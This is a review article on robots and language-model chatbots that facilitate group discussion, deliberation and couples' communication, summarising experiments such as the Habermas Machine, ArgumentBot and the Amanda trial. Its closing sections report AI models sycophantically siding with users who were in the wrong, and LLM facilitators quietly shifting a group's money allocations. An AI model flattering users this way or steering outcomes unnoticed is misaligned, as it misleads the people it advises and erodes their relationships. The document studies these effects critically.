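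A robot may be able to improve a conversation without speaking. Hamish Tennent, Solace Shen and Malte Jung built a robotic microphone that turns towards people to draw them in. *Micbot* (2019) reports a test on 36 groups of three solving a problem. The microphone moved to engage people in some groups, moved at random in others, and stayed still in the rest. People spread their "yes" and "mm-hm" responses more evenly among each other with the engaging microphone than with the still one, and groups that did so solved the problem better. But the engaging microphone was no better in this respect than the one that moved at random. Perhaps anything that moves on the table gets people to pay attention to each other.

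However, the experiment was too small to settle this. Three people in one conversation affect each other, so the sample size is the number of groups instead of the number of people. If the groups were divided equally, each condition had 12, enough to reliably detect only a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations or more.

A robot can also use its gaze, which is subtler still. In *Robot Gaze Can Mediate Participation Imbalance in Groups with Different Skill Levels* (Gillet, Cumbal and colleagues, 2021), 72 people played a word game in pairs, one fluent in Swedish and one learning it. The players gave clues and the robot had to guess the word, according to KTH's *Robots can use eye contact to draw out reluctant participants in group* (2021). When the learner was falling behind, the robot looked at them and waited. This led to more even participation than gaze that didn't adapt, without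 anyone telling the fluent speaker to be quiet or calling on the learner by name. How much people spoke overall still depended mostly on their own personalities.

In *A social robot mediator to foster collaboration and inclusion among children*, Gillet, van den Bos and Leite (2020) studied 39 children, 13 of whom had arrived in Sweden within the previous two years. The robot estimated how well the group was collaborating and chose its actions based on that estimate. The new arrivals became more outgoing and the other children collaborated more. Even after the robot had finished, the children behaved more generously towards others.

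Robots have had a more ambiguous effect on conflict. In *Using Robots to Moderate Team Conflict*, Jung, Martelaro and Hinds (2015) put 114 people into 57 teams to solve a problem. An actor in each team attacked someone personally or attacked their work, and the robot either tried to repair the damage or did nothing. According to Weisswange and colleagues' 2023 paper, the robot's repair attempts made people more aware that someone had broken a norm. That could help a team that needs to notice an insult before dealing with it, but harm one that would otherwise have let it pass. Human mediators don't always step in straight away. In some of the 25 video clips analysed in the 2023 paper, the mediator let a quarrel run, kept bystanders out of it and talked it over with the group afterwards.

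### Robots run by language models

A rule that counts seconds can detect that Ruth is quiet, but it can't tell whether she is bored, thinking or waiting for Malcolm to stop. A language model can use what people say. *Understanding LLM Intervention Explanations in Multi-Party Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) had 66 students in 24 groups hold discussions with two robots for about 15 minutes. After each turn, a language model decided whether a robot should step in and wrote down its reason. It made 610 decisions, about 25 per group. Researchers can read the reasons and look for bad judgement, which is hard to do with a robot that only follows a timer. However, the reasons are generated text and may not reflect what led to the decision.

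*HiBRIDGE* (2026) combines a learned dialogue manager, which helps decide what the robot should do, with a language model. Six pairs of students and researchers imagined that they were in a shopping centre, where the robot gave them directions, ran quizzes and made small talk. They then rated how well it balanced participation, among other things. The test compared two versions of the dialogue manager, so it can't show whether either version is better for a pair than having no robot. The 24 student groups each had two robots, so they don't allow a comparison with having no robot either.

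Timing is still a practical difficulty. *Fast Multi-Party Open-Ended Conversation with a Social Robot* (2025) describes an earlier robot for healthcare clinics that ran its language model on a local computer to avoid network delays. That robot couldn't recognise who was speaking, which made it harder to reply to the right person, and it had no gestures or gaze. In a lively conversation, someone else often starts talking within two seconds, so a robot that takes that long to ask a helpful question will often interrupt.

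Researchers are also moving towards more personal conversations. Only one of the 89 designs in the review was for support groups, where people with the same problem help each other. *Synchrony, Affect, and Perceived Autonomy in Virtual Robot-Facilitated Anxiety Support Groups* (2026) studied simulated groups of this kind. It measured synchrony, or how closely two members' nonverbal behaviour matches, and found that it was related to therapeutic outcomes in much the same way as in groups with a human facilitator. People's existing attitudes to robots also affected how they behaved. The paper suggests that designers could make robots try to increase synchrony and similar measures. The correlation alone doesn't justify this, because people's behaviour may match more closely as a result of feeling better, in which case a robot that increased synchrony would not reduce their anxiety.

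### Strangers and single sessions

Designers usually intend their robots for teams, families or groups of friends, but mostly test them on students who don't know each other. In about 37% of the experiments in Weisswange and colleagues' review, the people or conditions matched those the robot was designed for only partly or not at all. In Traeger's experiment, 73% of participants barely knew their teammates.

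Testing with strangers could bias the results in either direction. Strangers have no habits together, so a robot's joke may relax them more than it would a family that has argued for years. But strangers also have little at stake. When couples discussed a real disagreement on the turning stools, the stools had a positive effect on how intense the conflict felt and how many intimate moments the couples shared. They had no significant effect on how strangers related to each other.

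A group may also talk more in the first half-hour simply because the robot gives them something odd to talk about, as most people in these experiments had probably never sat at a table with one. Only repeated meetings would show whether the effect lasts, but just one of the 89 designs involved a group that met regularly, and few publications measured anything long afterwards.

In *Designing for Robot-Mediated Interaction*, researchers spent ten weeks improving a robot in a classroom of children from different cultures and language backgrounds. They learned, for example, to make the robot bilingual, to have it talk like a friend and to base its activities on things the children knew. These lessons can help get children to take part, but they don't show whether the children became closer to each other than they would have without the robot.

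### Leaning on the mediator

A robot could displace people within a conversation. Suppose it comes to every card evening and always asks Ruth what she thinks, which Joan used to do. If Joan has stopped because the robot now does it, Ruth speaks as much as before, but she has lost a friend's interest in her opinion.

Sebo, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *The Influence of Robot Verbal Support on Human Team Members*, found signs that a robot's praise can draw an outsider into a conversation. They recruited 39 groups of three teenagers and had two members of each group work together first, which made the third an outsider. All three then did a survival exercise with a robot. In 29 groups the robot supported people by name with remarks such as "good idea", and in the other ten it only answered questions. Outsiders talked slightly more after the robot praised them than after it praised someone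 else, while insiders talked slightly less. The gap between outsiders and insiders was about two seconds in the following minute.

One drawback is that the robot's support may have led insiders to encourage outsiders less. In groups without that support, outsiders received 28 seconds of "yeah" and "mm-hm" from the others, compared with about 15 seconds for each insider, so the two insiders, who were friends, were making an effort to welcome the outsider. In groups where the robot gave support, outsiders did not clearly receive this extra encouragement. Sebo and colleagues suggest that the insiders felt less need to provide it. The evidence is thin, because the interaction was only just significant (p = 0.045) and a direct comparison of outsiders with and without the robot's support found no significant difference.

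Neto and colleagues saw something similar in classmates. Children praised each other 0.36 times a minute without the robot, 0.12 times with a robot that prompted the quietest child every 15 seconds, and 0.06 times with one that mostly followed the conversation and prompted once a minute. But every group did the session without the robot first, so praise may also have dropped because children ran out of it or had less to say about the third and fourth tasks.

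To find out whether groups come to depend on a robot, researchers could have the same people meet with it for a couple of months and then take it away. If Joan starts asking Ruth again, little harm has been done. If both of them wait for a prompt that doesn't come, the robot has replaced a skill that the group used to have. To reduce this risk, a designer could have the robot prompt the others to ask Ruth, and do so less often as they learn.

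### Is even participation always better?

Neto and colleagues' results are a good test of this because their robot did what it was designed to do. They counted 12 of the 26 groups as unbalanced because one child had talked more than half the time before the robot arrived. In these groups, unevenness fell from 0.58 without the robot to 0.32 with the robot that prompted every 15 seconds. The robot probably didn't cause all of that fall, since groups picked for an unusually lopsided first conversation tend to have a more even one next time.

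The children with visual impairments offered about as many ideas as the sighted children, but the groups adopted 32% of their ideas, compared with 48% of the sighted children's. The robot made speaking time more equal but did not narrow this gap. Children also felt more heard with the gentler robot, and were less engaged with the task when the robot prompted them every 15 seconds. A few complained that the robot was unfair. In those cases, the child it seemed to ignore had been chatting a lot about something else, which its microphones had counted as speaking time.

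Komura and colleagues' study of doctors suggests a different objection, which is that people may not always be more satisfied when speaking time is more equal. Each group of one senior and two juniors held three discussions, one with a robot that ignored the senior and encouraged the juniors, one with a robot that treated everyone alike, and one with a robot that didn't move. The senior's speaking time differed between the three and tended to be shortest when the robot ignored them, but with ten groups no single comparison reached significance. Komura and colleagues interpret their results as showing that, when the robot didn't move, the juniors were less satisfied the more equal the speaking time was. They suggest that speaking up in front of a superior is stressful and that the robot's prompts eased some of that stress. A simpler possibility is that the juniors wanted to hear from the person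 who knew most.

Even if everyone is happy to speak, balance can compete with other goals. Weisswange and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment in which a robot helped groups play a collaborative game, either to improve their performance or to share the work evenly. Groups performed better when the robot prioritised performance and became more cohesive when it prioritised balance. A robot should probably prioritise performance when helping a surgical team and balance when helping a group of new neighbours.

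Sometimes one person should do most of the talking, as when Ruth puts down her cards one evening and starts to tell Joan and Malcolm about her husband's last weeks. But after a few minutes, a robot with the 20% rule would ask Malcolm what he thinks.

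## Can a chatbot help a group talk and decide together?

The evidence on chat facilitators is stronger than the evidence on robots, although nearly all of it comes from strangers who typed to each other for a few minutes. It is stronger partly because researchers can recruit hundreds of groups online, while most robot studies include a few dozen. Group chats also label every message with its sender and time, so a language model can start from a complete record of who said what, whereas a robot has to work out who is speaking.

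### How a model takes part

Software sends the group's conversation to a language model at chosen moments, and the model returns a message or nothing. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) used one of the simplest arrangements. Every 90 seconds during a ten-minute discussion, the platform sent OpenAI's GPT-4o its standing instructions, the participants' names, the time elapsed and remaining, and the whole transcript so far, including the model's own messages. Participants could also call on the model by typing "@Facilitator". The platform skipped a scheduled call if nobody had written anything yet or if the last message was the model's own.

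The model was instructed to make sure that everyone shared what they knew and to keep track of pros and cons. It was also told to be concise, but its messages averaged 79 words, compared with nine for human facilitators in the same experiment.

A chatbot that posts on a fixed schedule does so whether or not the group needs it. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) instead had their software check for new messages every ten seconds and use two calls to GPT-5. The first call scores three possible interventions from 0 to 100: a summary, a nudge to someone quiet, and a devil's-advocate message that argues for an option the group is neglecting. A nudge scores higher if someone hasn't written anything in the last eight to ten lines, and a devil's-advocate message scores higher if everyone has agreed quickly and nobody has objected. An intervention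 scores lower if one of the same kind was made recently. If the highest score is above 70, the second call writes the message. Otherwise, the software posts nothing. If somebody posts while the message is being prepared, the software discards it and starts again.

*Jarvis* (2026) describes two systems that use other methods to decide when to speak. Inner Thoughts generates thoughts that the group can't see and scores them to find a moment to contribute. DiscussLLM predicts at every turn whether to respond or stay silent.

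Choosing when to speak is hard for people too. For *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had 89 people chat in small groups about research or a trip they might take. Afterwards, they wrote factual messages that could have helped and marked where in the conversation each one belonged. The researchers then replayed the chats one turn at a time to 15 language models, which had to decide when to post each message.

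On average, the models picked a turn that at least one participant had marked as ideal in 19% of cases. People who hadn't been in the chat did so in 24%, and the best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, in 33%. Most of the models' mistakes were posting too early, with 46% of their messages coming before any participant would have wanted them and only 1% coming too late. When the models were given the finished conversation, they picked an ideal turn 58% of the time. In their recorded reasoning, 93% of the justifications for posting cited only the message's relevance to the current turn, and almost none mentioned waiting. An assistant like this would answer Ruth's question about the bus before Joan could.

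### A worked case of hidden information

Researchers testing whether a facilitator improves a group's decisions need a task with a right answer that the members can find only by pooling what they know. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced such a task, the hidden-profile task, in 1985. In Córdova's version, three people choose the best of three candidates for a professorship. Each candidate is rated on ten attributes, and the best has the most "exceptional" ratings. Everyone sees the ratings for four attributes, and each person also sees the ratings for two that the others don't. The table gives the number of exceptional ratings.

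| Who can see the ratings | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (four attributes) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Participant 1 only (mentorship, teaching) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Participant 2 only (funding, interdisciplinarity) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Participant 3 only (collaborations, research coverage) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All ten attributes | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Participant 1 adds the first two rows and prefers A. Participants 2 and 3 do the same and prefer B and C, respectively. If the group discusses only what everyone can see, C wins. If participant 3 mentions everything except A's collaborations, all three candidates tie at three.

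Groups often discuss and decide things badly. They spend more time on facts that everyone has than on facts only one person has, and people tend to bring up whatever supports the option they already prefer. Some members say very little, so the others don't learn what they know. A chatbot facilitator that gets quiet members to talk might fix at least this last problem.

### More information, and sometimes better decisions

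Alsobay and colleagues recruited 1,475 people and formed 281 groups of five to choose which of three invented cities should host a sporting event. Each member received about half of 30 facts about the cities. Together the facts clearly favoured Eldoron, but each member's share made Myloria look best. The researchers randomly assigned about 70 groups to each of four conditions: no facilitator, a written reminder at the start to share information, a sixth participant as facilitator, or a language model as facilitator. The human facilitators were ordinary participants who received the same core instructions as the model.

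Groups with the model mentioned 2.9 more facts than groups without help, an effect of 0.61 standard deviations, even though their conversations weren't longer. They also mentioned more facts than groups with a reminder or a human facilitator, neither of which clearly did better than groups without help. All five members contributed a new fact in 61% of groups with the model, compared with 39% of groups without help and 47% of groups with a human facilitator.

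The model probably achieved this by calling on people. It addressed someone by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for human facilitators, and nearly a quarter of the facilitators never did so. Some participants were glad of the prompting, but others found it uncomfortable, and one reported feeling singled out. People rated the model better than the human facilitators at drawing out and summarising information, but also more distracting.

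Decisions did not improve. Without help, 31% of groups chose Eldoron, compared with 21% of those given the reminder, 30% with a human facilitator and 23% with the model. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Based on the facts they mentioned, 63% of the groups helped by the model should have chosen Eldoron, but many of these still chose the city they had favoured from the start.

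Córdova and colleagues assigned 138 groups of three to have no facilitator, a private AI assistant for each member, or one shared assistant that wrote to the whole group. Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (33%) chose the right candidate. With each kind of assistant, 26 of 46 (57%) did.

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this. Córdova's facilitator could argue against a hasty consensus, while Alsobay's wasn't instructed to. The hiring task was also easier, because one member of each group favoured the right candidate from the start. And although Córdova's shared assistant wasn't given any ratings, its instructions listed which attributes each member alone could see. A facilitator in an ordinary meeting rarely has such information in advance, for example that only Malcolm has read the lease.

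Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for A. The odds of a unanimous vote, for any candidate, were more than four times as high with an assistant as without one. Part of the gain in correct groups may therefore come from groups in which two people already favored A and the third went along. This would help explain why the private assistants improved the results without clearly increasing the number of private facts people shared about A.

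People rated the shared assistant higher than the private one on seven of eight questions, with the largest gap in how much they felt they were collaborating with it. Some people with private assistants disliked that each member got different messages. A shared assistant seems better for a group whose members have to trust each other afterwards, since nobody has to wonder what messages the others got.

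### Arguments that nobody has made

A group can also miss a point because no member has thought of it. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) asked 66 experts about AI in healthcare and compiled a list of arguments from their answers. Their program, ArgumentBot, joins a ten-minute chat on the subject. After two, five and eight minutes, a language model compares the conversation with the list, randomly picks an argument nobody has made, and posts it as a question beginning "Have you considered", with a sentence of explanation.

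Two randomised trials in the UK included 1,786 and 2,611 people, in groups of four or five. Some groups had no bot. In the others, the bot was called "Alex", with or without the label "Moderator". The second trial added two versions with labels that identified the bot as AI.

The bot broadened the discussions. In the first trial, groups with the bot made an average of 16.2 distinct arguments, against 14.7 without it. In the second, the averages ranged from 16.2 to 17.4 across the four versions of the bot, against 15.4 without it. These counts exclude the bot's own messages but include its suggestions when people took them up. The bot offered each group up to three new arguments, so a gain of one or two could come entirely from people replying to it. Presenting the bot as a moderator worked in both trials, but presenting it as an ordinary participant worked only in the first.

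The bot didn't change how evenly people participated. In the second trial, people with the bot felt that members had a less equal chance to contribute, and with three of the four versions they rated the discussion as less representative, by 0.15 to 0.19 standard deviations. Vuk and colleagues had predicted the opposite. One of their transcripts may show why. A participant wondered how empathetic a chatbot could be, and the bot responded by asking whether the group had considered AI's skill at spotting rare symptoms. The next person to write agreed with the bot and didn't address the remark about empathy.

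Labelling the bot as AI made no significant difference to the number of arguments, which is encouraging for designers who want, or are legally required, to disclose it. But everyone in these trials was a paid volunteer, so the trials can't show who would avoid a discussion run by AI. Jungherr (2025) warns that public deliberation loses some of its legitimacy if people who are uncomfortable with AI opt out.

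### When there is no right answer

Most groups have to settle on something that suits everyone rather than find a correct answer. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked groups of three to split real money between charities, a total of $7,200 across the project. Each group discussed three sets of charities for five minutes each. One study of 204 people compared three language models as facilitators. Another, of 675 people, compared having no facilitator with having one that mainly summarised or one that looked for common problems, such as drifting off topic or agreeing too soon.

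Facilitation did not significantly increase agreement in either study, but people consistently preferred having it, mainly because they thought it made the discussion more inclusive. However, both the transcripts and the surveys showed that participation was about as unequal as before.

The facilitators also shifted some charities' share of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points, although agreement within the groups was no higher. If Ruth, Joan and Malcolm were dividing £1,000 of card-club money, a shift of that size would move £55 without any of them having argued for it. This analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating. Still, participants reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where the facilitator influenced the result, so their trust ratings would not have revealed the influence.

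### The Habermas Machine

A facilitator can also write the agreement itself. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried this before most of the experiments above, with a system named after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with over 5,000 people in the UK, usually in groups of five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. It works like this:

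1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32, that try to express what the members have in common.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts. The researchers trained it on rankings by earlier participants.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the best drafts.
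5. The members rank these drafts themselves, and the winner goes back to the group.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of the winner. The system uses the critiques to produce new statements, and the group ranks those.

Suppose Malcolm wants to close his street to cars every Sunday, Ruth wants to keep it open, and Joan wants to close it one Sunday a month. Each prefers a different one of three drafts, so counting first choices gives a tie. The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares the drafts in pairs using everyone's full ranking. If the model predicts that Malcolm and Ruth both rank the monthly closure second, that draft wins, because Ruth and Joan prefer it to the weekly closure, and Malcolm and Joan prefer it to the open street. The rule also prevents two nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote.

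A wrong prediction can change the result. If the weekly closure is Joan's second choice but the model places it first, the weekly closure wins instead. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out that such errors may be more common for people who write in non-standard English or don't express their views clearly. They suggest letting people see and correct the predictions.

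To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training and were offered a bonus for writing the statement the others preferred. The others preferred the system's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were longer, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. The mediators weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the system is better than a skilled mediator.

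People preferred the statement revised after the critiques to the first one about two times in three, and a separate experiment showed that this wasn't just because it came later. People with the minority opinion made up 29% of each divided group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

The groups ended up less divided, with more members on the same side of a question. Tessler and colleagues found that the gap between the percentages of members on each side widened by about eight points on average. The gap didn't change when people only read and rated each other's opinions. Human mediators seemed to bring people together to a similar extent when groups preferred their statements to the AI's, so the effect may come from the procedure more than from AI. In a citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population,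 opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, for example, but opinion on Brexit did not change.

In a letter to Science, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argued that people's trust in the system may rest on a misunderstanding of its design, as MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'* reports. People might accept a statement more readily because they assume a machine is objective. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) relays Volpe's objection that Habermas himself didn't argue for steering deliberation towards consensus. Tessler and colleagues answer this kind of objection by arguing that a group statement can record disagreement, and that people may endorse it because the process was fair.

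Later work has mostly focused on larger groups. Tessler and colleagues (2026) propose splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement of common ground at each table, and then combining the statements in stages. *Habermolt* (2026) goes further and has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because taking part still requires time to read and write.

This may be a reasonable trade for a national consultation, but it does nothing for relationships, because the members of a Habermas Machine group interact only with the system, never with each other. Tessler and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that participants lose the chance to build relationships. Their 2026 paper adds that trust, empathy and reciprocity are largely absent, and that a policy may fail in practice if the people who agreed on it don't trust each other. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications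 of the ACM, argues for designing AI to support these human elements of deliberation.

### Did the groups get on better?

A group can pick the right professor without its members liking each other more. Most of these experiments measured decisions and information, and included a question or two about how people felt.

| Study | What people were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alsobay and colleagues | Repeating the task with the same group or a new one | 77–80% chose the same group in every condition |
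| Córdova and colleagues | Mutual respect within the group | No clear difference |
| Vuk and colleagues | How well the discussion represented them and others | Lower with most versions of the bot |
| Parisi and colleagues | Trust in the process | Higher with facilitators that shifted the result |

Only Alsobay and colleagues asked anything close to whether people wanted to meet again. Calling on people by name didn't put them off their group, which is mildly reassuring. But if nearly four in five people would stay with their group without any facilitator, there isn't much room for improvement. With 70 groups per condition, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, and Córdova's, with 46, only somewhat larger ones. Someone could also trust a process without trusting the other people in it.

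Participants in all four experiments answered questions straight after the task and had no reason to expect to see each other again. A group that meets regularly might react quite differently to an assistant. Joan might be relieved that she no longer has to keep Malcolm to the point. But a group could come to rely on a chat assistant, as it might on a robot, and Córdova and colleagues warn that groups could lose the ability to organise themselves.

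An experiment on pairs came closer to measuring a relationship. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in a divisive political conversation an assistant that suggested wordings, which the person could use, change or ignore. The other person rated the conversation as better, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views. Neither changed their position on the policy, whereas the Habermas Machine's groups moved closer on policy without talking to each other.

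## Can AI help partners, parents and friends talk to each other?

Partners, parents and friends have to keep dealing with each other after a conversation, unlike the pairs who discussed politics in Argyle and colleagues' experiment. Whether they get on better a month later therefore matters more than how one conversation went, but few researchers have measured it. Most have asked people how they feel straight after a single session, and often they have asked only one person in the relationship.

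An AI system can talk to both people together or advise one of them in private. Talking together lets each person correct the other's account, but both have to agree to it. One person can get private advice without the other's agreement, and this is already common. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked AI for relationship advice.

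### Talking to both partners

Early robots for couples couldn't follow an argument. Kip1, a desk object that monitors how two people speak to each other, shivers when their voices get too loud (Pettinati and Arkin, 2019). In *Design and evaluation of a peripheral robotic conversation companion*, couples looked more at a Kip1 that reacted to them than at one that moved regardless of what they did, but it didn't distract them from talking. A robot can apparently react to a quarrel without interrupting it. The study doesn't show whether couples became gentler with each other, and loudness is a crude signal, since people also raise their voices when they laugh. Pettinati and Arkin think a robot needs to combine several signals to reliably detect that a relationship is under strain.

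Dina Utami and Timothy Bickmore's 2019 robot counsellor, a talking humanoid head, led romantic couples through two relationship exercises. Couples tend to answer a counsellor's questions together. Suppose the robot asks Ruth's nephew Owen and his partner Priya what they enjoyed about their last holiday. Owen mentions the beach and pauses, then Priya adds that they liked the food. The robot has to detect when both have finished, because it will talk over Priya if it treats Owen's pause as the end of the answer.

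Couples reported more intimacy and better mood after a session of relationship exercises with Utami and Bickmore's robot. According to the review *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (2020), a person controlled the robot, although Utami and Bickmore were working towards an automated one. The review also lists the study as having no control group, so the robot may not have caused the improvement. Couples who set aside time for the same exercises might also feel closer using a leaflet.

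Most later systems join the couple's text messages, where there are no pauses to interpret. *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (Jiang, Yeo et al., 2026) describes two. PocketBot sends long-distance couples pre-written prompts for jokes, making up after a quarrel, and "deep talk" about values and hopes. Remini uses AI to help couples reminisce about good times. Its users felt more in tune with each other, and found their partners more responsive, than couples who had minimal guidance.

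Jiang and colleagues also built a chatbot of their own to find out which part of such a system does the work. They randomly assigned 36 couples to three versions of it in a Telegram group chat:

- The basic version asked three questions, such as what dream each person had always had but never pursued, and did nothing else.
- The supportive version asked the same questions, explained why it was asking and responded warmly to the answers.
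- The full version did all this and then turned to the listener. After the question about dreams, it asked what small thing the listener could do or say to help their partner feel more confident about pursuing it.

Couples opened up more with the supportive and full versions of the chatbot than with the basic one, but only those who used the full version felt closer afterwards. People rated closeness by choosing from seven pictures of two circles overlapping to different degrees. In a pilot with six couples, partners rarely offered each other support unless the chatbot prompted them to.

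The result is encouraging because the version that brought people closer was the one that left it to the partner to respond. The chatbot's own warmth didn't seem to crowd out the partner's, since couples with the supportive version were warmer to each other than couples with the basic one. By contrast, the teenagers in Sebo and colleagues' experiment may have responded to a robot's praise by encouraging the outsider less, but they had only just met her.

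The evidence is limited, though. Only 12 couples used each version, and Jiang and colleagues caution that the effect on closeness was slightly smaller than their study could reliably detect. Small studies that do find an effect tend to overestimate it. Couples also spent much longer with the full version, an average of 108 minutes compared with 73 and 42 for the others, and the extra time talking may have made them feel closer whatever the chatbot asked. The partners typed from separate places, most had been together for only a few years, and nobody checked whether the closeness lasted.

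The chatbot was also designed to keep to pleasant topics to avoid upsetting anyone. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had pairs of people work through a dispute with an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator. The AI reduced negative emotion significantly more than the human novices did.

They also looked at whether mediators helped people find deals that were better for both. In the father's argument with his ex-wife about the school holidays, suppose he gives eight points to having the children for the summer fortnight and two to having them at Christmas, and she gives two and eight. Splitting both holidays evenly gives each parent five points, but if he takes the summer and she takes Christmas, each gets eight. To find this trade, each has to admit to caring less about one of the holidays, which angry people are reluctant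 to do.

In disputes with room for such trades, the AI seemed to help more than the novice human mediators did, but the result was only marginally significant. The Habermas Machine was also compared with mediators who weren't professionals. It would be harder to outperform an experienced family mediator, or to help a couple with two children and a mortgage.

### Advising one partner

*The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2025) reports the best trial of private relationship advice. Amanda is GPT-4o instructed to act as a relationship therapist. It was told to reflect back what the user said, ask one question at a time, and give no advice until after at least ten exchanges. The trial included 258 people, each with a specific problem in their relationship. Half of them discussed that problem with Amanda for 20 to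 30 minutes.

The other half did a writing exercise from earlier research on marriage. They described a recent disagreement, then wrote about how a neutral person who wanted the best for everyone would see it, what made it hard to take that view, and how they might take that view over the next two weeks.

Both groups improved on 13 of 14 measures, including satisfaction with the relationship and communication about the problem. There was almost no difference between them. On a scale of satisfaction that runs to about 20 points, Amanda's users went from 15.89 to 16.46 over two weeks and the writers went from 16.58 to 16.95. The standard deviation at the start was about 4.4, so the effect of Amanda over the writing exercise was:

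(0.57 − 0.37) ÷ 4.4 ≈ 0.05 standard deviations

Amanda's only clear advantage was that its users reported, right after the session, less of a pattern in which one partner presses for a discussion and the other avoids it. Two weeks later, that difference had disappeared.

The trial suggests that Amanda is about as good as four good prompts on paper. It doesn't show that either works, because there was no untreated group and many quarrels seem less serious after two weeks. Most participants were also fairly happy to begin with, which left little room to improve. Vowels and colleagues left out people who didn't finish their task, which may make both look better than they would in everyday use.

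The users' partners never answered any questions. If Owen tells the researchers that he and Priya now communicate better, Priya may agree, or she may have noticed only that he has stopped bringing things up. A change in one person's view of a relationship can be valuable, but it is weaker evidence of improvement than matching, independent reports from both people.

*When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025) is even further from measuring a change in anyone's relationship. Thirteen therapists and other clinicians wrote replies to 18 short scenarios from couples therapy, knowing they were competing with ChatGPT. Colleagues voted for the best human reply to each scenario, and the researchers picked ChatGPT's best. A panel of 830 Americans then read either the human or the ChatGPT replies and rated them on qualities such as how caring and suitable they were.

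The panel could barely tell who had written what. They correctly identified 56% of the therapists' replies and 51% of ChatGPT's, where guessing would get 50%. They gave ChatGPT's replies an average of 27.7 on a scale from 5 to 35, against 26.1 for the therapists'. ChatGPT's replies were almost twice as long, and the researchers think the extra context may have raised their ratings.

No couple received any of these replies. Only 18% of the panel had ever been in couples therapy, and a reply that reads well to an outsider might be wrong for a couple who have heard it before. A therapist also has to decide what to do when one partner walks out of the room. So the study shows that ChatGPT can write replies that people outside the relationship think are good. Despite its problems, Amanda's trial at least had participants report on their own relationships.

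### Hearing one side

A chatbot that hears from only one partner lacks the other's account, and its training may lead it to tell the user what they want to hear. Suppose Owen invites an old friend to stay for a week without asking his partner, Priya, and they argue about it. He tells a chatbot that the friend had nowhere else to go but leaves out, perhaps because he has forgotten, that Priya has an exam on Monday. A sycophantic chatbot would tell him he is a generous friend, whereas a careful one would ask how the week looks from Priya's side.

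Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 language models do the latter. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and chose only posts where the community's verdict was that they were. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. The Reddit users had read only one side too, and they still found against the poster, so a one-sided account doesn't force an adviser to agree. (The researchers tested the models in 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.)

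Cheng and colleagues then ran three randomised experiments to see how such agreement affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own past, such as one about excluding somebody or overstepping a boundary, with a chatbot for eight rounds. Afterwards, participants rated how far they had been in the right, and whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves. The average of the last three ratings measured their willingness to repair the relationship.

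| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The last two columns give the difference, in points on a seven-point scale, between people whose adviser agreed with them and people whose adviser didn't. The effect was smallest for real conflicts, probably because people already have a view of their own quarrels, but half a point is still a lot after one short chat. Participants who imagined a conflict also wrote a message to the other person. In an analysis of such messages, 75% of people with the critical adviser admitted fault or apologised, compared with 50% of people with the agreeable one.

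The live chat compared two chatbots, neither of them neutral. Instructions in an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The gap between the groups could therefore come from flattery that made people less willing to apologise, criticism that made them more willing, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as agreement.

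*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did use a neutral chatbot, which offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In an additional study, 1,099 people each had one conversation with a chatbot about a conflict. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. This suggests that part of the earlier effect came from the critical chatbot, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result, because blame isn't the same as willingness to apologise.

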